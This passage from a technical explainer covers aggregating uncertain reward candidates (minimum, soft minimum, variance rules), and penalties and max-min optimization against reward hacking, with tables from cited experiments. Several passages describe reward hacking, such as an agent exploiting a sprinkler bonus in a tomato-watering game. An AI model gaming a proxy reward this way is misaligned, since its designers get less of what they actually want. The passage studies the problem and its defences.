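Adding a constant to one candidate can change which plan has the best worst case, though it doesn't change which plan has the highest weighted sum. In the robot's first example, moving the furniture scores 2 under R₁ and 0 under R₂, and cleaning around it scores 1 and 3. The plans' lowest scores are 0 and 1, so a robot that chooses the best worst case cleans around the furniture. If the designer subtracts 10 from R₁, the lowest scores become −8 and −9, so the robot moves the furniture.

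A designer can choose a reference option and shift every candidate so that this option scores 0. The robot then prefers the reference to any option that even one candidate ranks lower, so the choice of reference can decide what the robot does. If the reference is cleaning around the furniture, moving the furniture scores 1 under R₁ and −3 under R₂, so the robot cleans around it. If the reference is moving the furniture, cleaning around it scores −1 under R₁, so the robot moves it.

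Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three ways of setting the zero:

- **The initial state.** The robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain.
- **The average features from training.** An uncertain robot tries to reproduce what it would have encountered in training.
- **The log normalizing constant.** For each set of weights, the designer adds up exp(reward) over all possible paths and subtracts the logarithm of the total. This roughly corrects for how much reward the map offers under those weights.

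The training averages worked best. The researchers think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the robot could usually find a path like the ones it would have taken in training. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation.

Subtracting μ_i makes each candidate's average score on the training data 0, which gives the candidates a similar zero point. But the minimum across candidates also depends on their scales, so dividing by a tiny training spread still magnifies a candidate's low scores.

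The main drawback of worst-case planning is that the robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. In the paper's example, it would avoid a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that using the distribution to decide what to ask the designer will be more important than planning cautiously with it. They also warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward. For example, if the terrain features were the red, green and blue values of each square's color, probably no weighted sum of them would describe what the designer wants.

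A robot can also act on its best guess but stop before doing something it can't undo. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, study two learned rewards that conflict, as when Alice says she wants avocado toast but usually picks cake. Bayes' rule can give nonsense here, because every possible reward fits one of the two sources badly. They instead spread the probability over a broader set of rewards and subtract a penalty when the robot chooses an action:

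penalty = λ × average over candidates of max(0, Q_i(do nothing) − Q_i(action))

Q_i is the future reward the robot could still collect under candidate i, and λ sets the strength. The robot can start an ambitious plan and pause at the step that would ruin its prospects under another candidate. A broader set of rewards protects more of these prospects but gives the robot less guidance about what to do now. The average also depends on the candidates' units. In the normalized example, each unit of y that an action puts out of reach reduces the future reward under candidate B by 100, or by 5 after weighting by B's credence.

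### What one extreme score can do

Suppose five normalized candidates have equal credence, and four of them give a plan a score of 0. The table shows the plan's combined score if the fifth gives it 100 or −100. The *soft minimum* in the last row is −(1/k) ln(Σ w_i exp(−k Z_i)), here with k = 1. It approaches the mean as k goes to 0 and the minimum as k grows.

| Rule | Fifth candidate scores 100 | Fifth candidate scores −100 |
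|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20 | −20 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | −100 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −20 | −60 |
| Soft minimum | 0.2 | −98.4 |

With the mean, one huge score in either direction can decide the outcome. The median prevents this, but it also ignores an extreme score that is correct. If only the fifth candidate penalizes a plan for flooding the flat, the robot will still carry out the plan. When one candidate has more than half the credence, a credence-weighted median always equals that candidate's score. In the earlier example, the robot would ignore the 5% chance of a leaking pipe, however much damage the leak could do.

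Taking the minimum prevents a huge positive score from deciding which plan is chosen, but it also means that a low score from any candidate can rule out a plan. The minimum doesn't depend on credences, so a candidate with 0.1% credence has as much effect as one with 95%. The soft minimum does use credences, but they have little effect on extreme scores. In the table's example, lowering the fifth candidate's credence from 20% to 5% only raises the soft minimum from −98.4 to about −97.

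Subtracting the standard deviation can penalize a plan for a huge positive score, because that score also increases the disagreement among candidates. If all the other candidates score the plan 0, the high score raises the plan's total when the candidate giving it has more than half the credence, and lowers the total when that candidate has less than half. In the table, the total falls to −20, although no candidate scores the plan below 0.

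When the cleaning robot with four units of effort maximizes the minimum of the two candidates, it spends about 99% of its effort on dirt, whereas with the mixture it spent everything on furniture. Candidate A is x and normalized B is 100y, so very little effort on furniture brings B up to A's level.

The minimum does worse if the robot can't avoid lowering B's score. Suppose each unit of dirt removed in a cluttered house also changes y by −0.05. Normalized B then falls by 5 for every unit that A gains. The mixture still rises by 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, so the robot cleans. Under the minimum, the robot doesn't clean at all because of B, which has only 5% credence. Under the soft minimum with k = 1, it stops after removing 0.22 units of dirt. If the designer hadn't normalized B, the robot would have stopped after about 5.7 units, so a tiny training spread can distort both cautious rules and sums.

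None of these rules removes an error that all the candidates share. With the earlier candidates x + 8y, x + 10y and x + 12y, a unit of y still adds 10 to the median and 8 to the minimum.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) derives the soft minimum from an imagined opponent who shifts probability toward low scores. The opponent incurs a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the original and shifted probabilities. The result is close to the mean when the penalty is weighted heavily and close to the minimum when the weight is near zero. If the scores are normally distributed, the result is exactly the mean minus half of k times the variance, which resembles a common rule for combining reward models.

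With other distributions, the variance rule can be far more pessimistic than the soft minimum. When the fifth candidate scores 100, the variance is 1,600 and the rule gives 20 − 800 = −780. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the soft minimum is sensitive to a single low score when k is large. But with only five models, the estimated variance typically has an error of about 71%. They also point out that the penalty helps only if disagreement between the models reflects real uncertainty.

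Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum worked worse in practice than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. Hahami and colleagues explain such results by noting that the minimum discards every score but one.

### The soft minimum in training

Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (*RVPO*, 2026) used the soft minimum to train language models on several rewards at once. They wanted to stop a model from making up for a failure on one criterion with a high score on another. Like GDPO, their method normalizes each reward within a group of answers to the same prompt, but it then combines the rewards with the soft minimum instead of the average.

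In the main experiment, a language model judged answers to medical questions on 5 to 17 criteria per question. The table shows a 14-billion-parameter model's scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health questions, each averaged over five training runs.

| How the rewards were combined | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of normalized rewards (GDPO) | 0.207 | 0.042 |
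| One overall score from the judge | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| Minimum | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Soft minimum, with k rising from 0.5 to 2 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

The soft minimum mainly reduced the decline late in training. At 7 billion parameters, its final score was 0.152, slightly below the 0.160 for both the overall score and the variance rule. The results depended heavily on k. In single runs at that size, raising k from 0.5 to 2 gave a final score of 0.204, but raising it from 1 to 2 gave 0.

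Focusing on the lowest score can also give too much influence to a faulty reward. Montero and colleagues flipped half of the judge's verdicts on one criterion at random, which turned it into pure noise. That criterion received 2.1 times an equal share of the weight under the minimum and 1.2 times under the soft minimum. The final benchmark scores hardly changed in either case.

These experiments don't test scores as extreme as 100 or −100, because normalizing within groups of 16 answers again kept every score within 3.75 of zero. A scale frozen on training data has no such limit. The designers also wanted all of the criteria, so a low score on any of them was a real failure, but when the candidates are rival hypotheses, the lowest score may come from a candidate that is wrong.

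### Penalizing unfamiliar states

A designer can also keep the mixture and penalize the policy for visiting unfamiliar states. Laidlaw and colleagues start from a reference policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, and a proxy whose correlation r with the true reward is positive on the states and actions that this policy visits. They define *reward hacking* as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy earns. Their lower bound on the true reward, described earlier, leads to this objective:

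average proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. For the mixture M = 0.95x + 5y, if A is the true reward, λ is 0.05. This value is enough to cancel the gain from the earlier policy that always goes to the one training state in 10,000 where y is 1.

Language-model training usually penalizes changes in how the policy chooses actions. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize changes in which states and actions the policy visits, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step ended up with blood sugar far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two penalties are the same. To estimate χ², the researchers train a second network, called a *discriminator*, to distinguish the new policy's states and actions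 from the reference policy's.

They tested the penalty in five environments, each with a flawed proxy. In the pandemic simulation, for example, the proxy leaves out the political cost of restrictions. In the tomato-watering game, it gives a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The table shows the true reward (higher is better).

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
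|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Blood sugar | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | not run |
| Tomato watering | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

Without a penalty, optimizing the proxy always led to reward hacking. The χ² penalty prevented it in all five environments. Training with the penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the traffic and blood-sugar simulations, but only about 11% in the pandemic simulation.

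These results are for the best penalty strength in each environment, which the researchers identified using the true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the strength this way. However, the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths than the penalties on actions.

### Planning for the worst reward that fits the data

The bound behind this penalty can be looser than necessary. For a proxy with r = 0.5 and a policy with χ² = 1 that leaves the average proxy reward unchanged, the bound allows the average true reward to fall by 1.73 standard deviations. But no reward's average can shift by more than 1 standard deviation at that divergence.

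Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, compute the exact worst case. They consider every reward function that has a fixed mean, a fixed variance and a fixed correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. They then look for the policy whose lowest average reward over this whole set is as high as possible. With the mean set to 0 and the variance to 1, the policy maximizes

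r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

where g is the policy's average normalized proxy reward. The choice of mean and variance doesn't affect which policy is best.

The formula follows from splitting each possible true reward into two parts. One is r times the normalized proxy and contributes r g. The other is uncorrelated with the proxy and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). In the worst case, this second part is low exactly where the policy has increased its visits. The total shift in visits has a squared size of χ², of which g² lies along the proxy, so the second part's worst-case effect depends only on the remaining χ² − g². In the example with r = 0.5 and g = 0, the worst possible loss is 0.87 standard deviations instead of 1.73.

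The next table compares this max–min method with the χ² penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues. All numbers are in standard deviations under the reference policy, which scores 0.

| Environment | True reward, χ² penalty | True reward, max–min | Worst case, χ² penalty | Worst case, max–min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Blood sugar | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
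| Chatbot | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Tomato watering | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

The max–min policies had a better worst case everywhere, as expected, since only they were trained to improve it. They earned less true reward in three of the five environments. For the chatbot, Liu, Sun and Zheng also tried an ensemble of reward models without their method. The ensemble improved on the reference policy by less than half as much as max–min did.

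A set defined only by mean, variance and correlation contains many absurd rewards. The researchers therefore restricted the set to weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, the resulting policies earned more true reward than the general max–min policies. Even under the worst reward in this smaller set, they did slightly better than the reference policy. But this extra protection depends on having the right list of features. When the researchers redefined the set using the true reward's features, some of which the proxy lacked, the policies' worst case fell below the reference policy.

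#### States with no data

Liu, Sun and Zheng point out that their constraints do not restrict rewards for states and actions that the reference policy never visits. These have zero weight in the mean, the variance and the correlation, so a reward can be arbitrarily bad there and still satisfy the constraints. Normalization has the same limitation.

The worst-case numbers in the table leave out visits to such states. In the tomato game, the policy trained with the χ² penalty spent about 0.025% of its time in them, and the max–min policy about 0.001%. If an unseen state could be worth −10,000, these visits would lower the two policies' worst cases by 2.5 and 0.1 respectively. The difference between those reductions is much larger than the difference in the table.

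In theory, both methods impose an unlimited penalty for entering an unseen state, but in practice the penalty depends on the discriminator recognizing the state as unseen. In the traffic simulation, training the discriminator for longer roughly halved the χ² policy's visits to unseen states. In the pandemic and blood-sugar simulations, the discriminator detected no unseen states for any policy, possibly because it couldn't recognize rare events.

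### What caution costs and what it requires

A penalty on unfamiliar states also discourages improvements that would increase reward under every candidate. Suppose the robot can choose to reach only the best training states, as measured by x, while y stays at its average. With λ = 0.05, the mixture's gain and the penalty are as follows.

| States the robot reaches | Gain in the mixture | Penalty | Net |
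|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 in 100 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Best 1 in 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Best 1 in 3.5 million | 4.9 | 93 | −88 |

The robot therefore settles for moderately clean rooms, even if a new tool would let it clean far better. If the best behavior requires a state that the reference policy never visits, no finite penalty allows it. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any r between 0 and 1, there are environments where their bound can't guarantee an improvement, even though a better policy stays within familiar states. Eisenstein and colleagues note that designers want a policy to move away from the reference when they can be confident that it will do better.

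Setting the penalty strength λ requires knowing r, and the right λ depends on which candidate is true. If A is true, λ should be 0.05. If B is true, M's correlation with the true reward is only about 0.05, and λ should be 0.95. At that strength, the penalty is at least as large as any gain from removing more dirt, so a robot that must be protected in both cases gains nothing by cleaning better than it did before.

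Optimizing with a poor choice of r can be worse than not optimizing at all. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and the max–min policy earned less true reward than the reference policy at seven of them in the traffic simulation and six in the pandemic simulation. They chose r by the worst-case score of the resulting policy, which doesn't require the true reward, but they say no principled method exists. They suggest collecting true-reward labels for a sample of the reference policy's states and estimating r from those. With 100 labels and a measured correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 0.58 to 0.79. They also suggest looking for a policy that doesn't fall far short of the best one at any value of r, but leave this to future work.

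These limits work best when the optimizer causes the distribution shift, because the robot can then stay close to what it did before. In a new environment, it may have no familiar states to return to. If every room in a cluttered house has y near 1, even standing still is unfamiliar, and a penalty based on the training flats can't distinguish good plans from bad ones. The designer would have to run the reference policy in the new house and collect true-reward labels there to estimate r. But a single label from a state where y is 1 is enough to tell A from C, so those labels may be more useful for correcting the credences than for setting a penalty.
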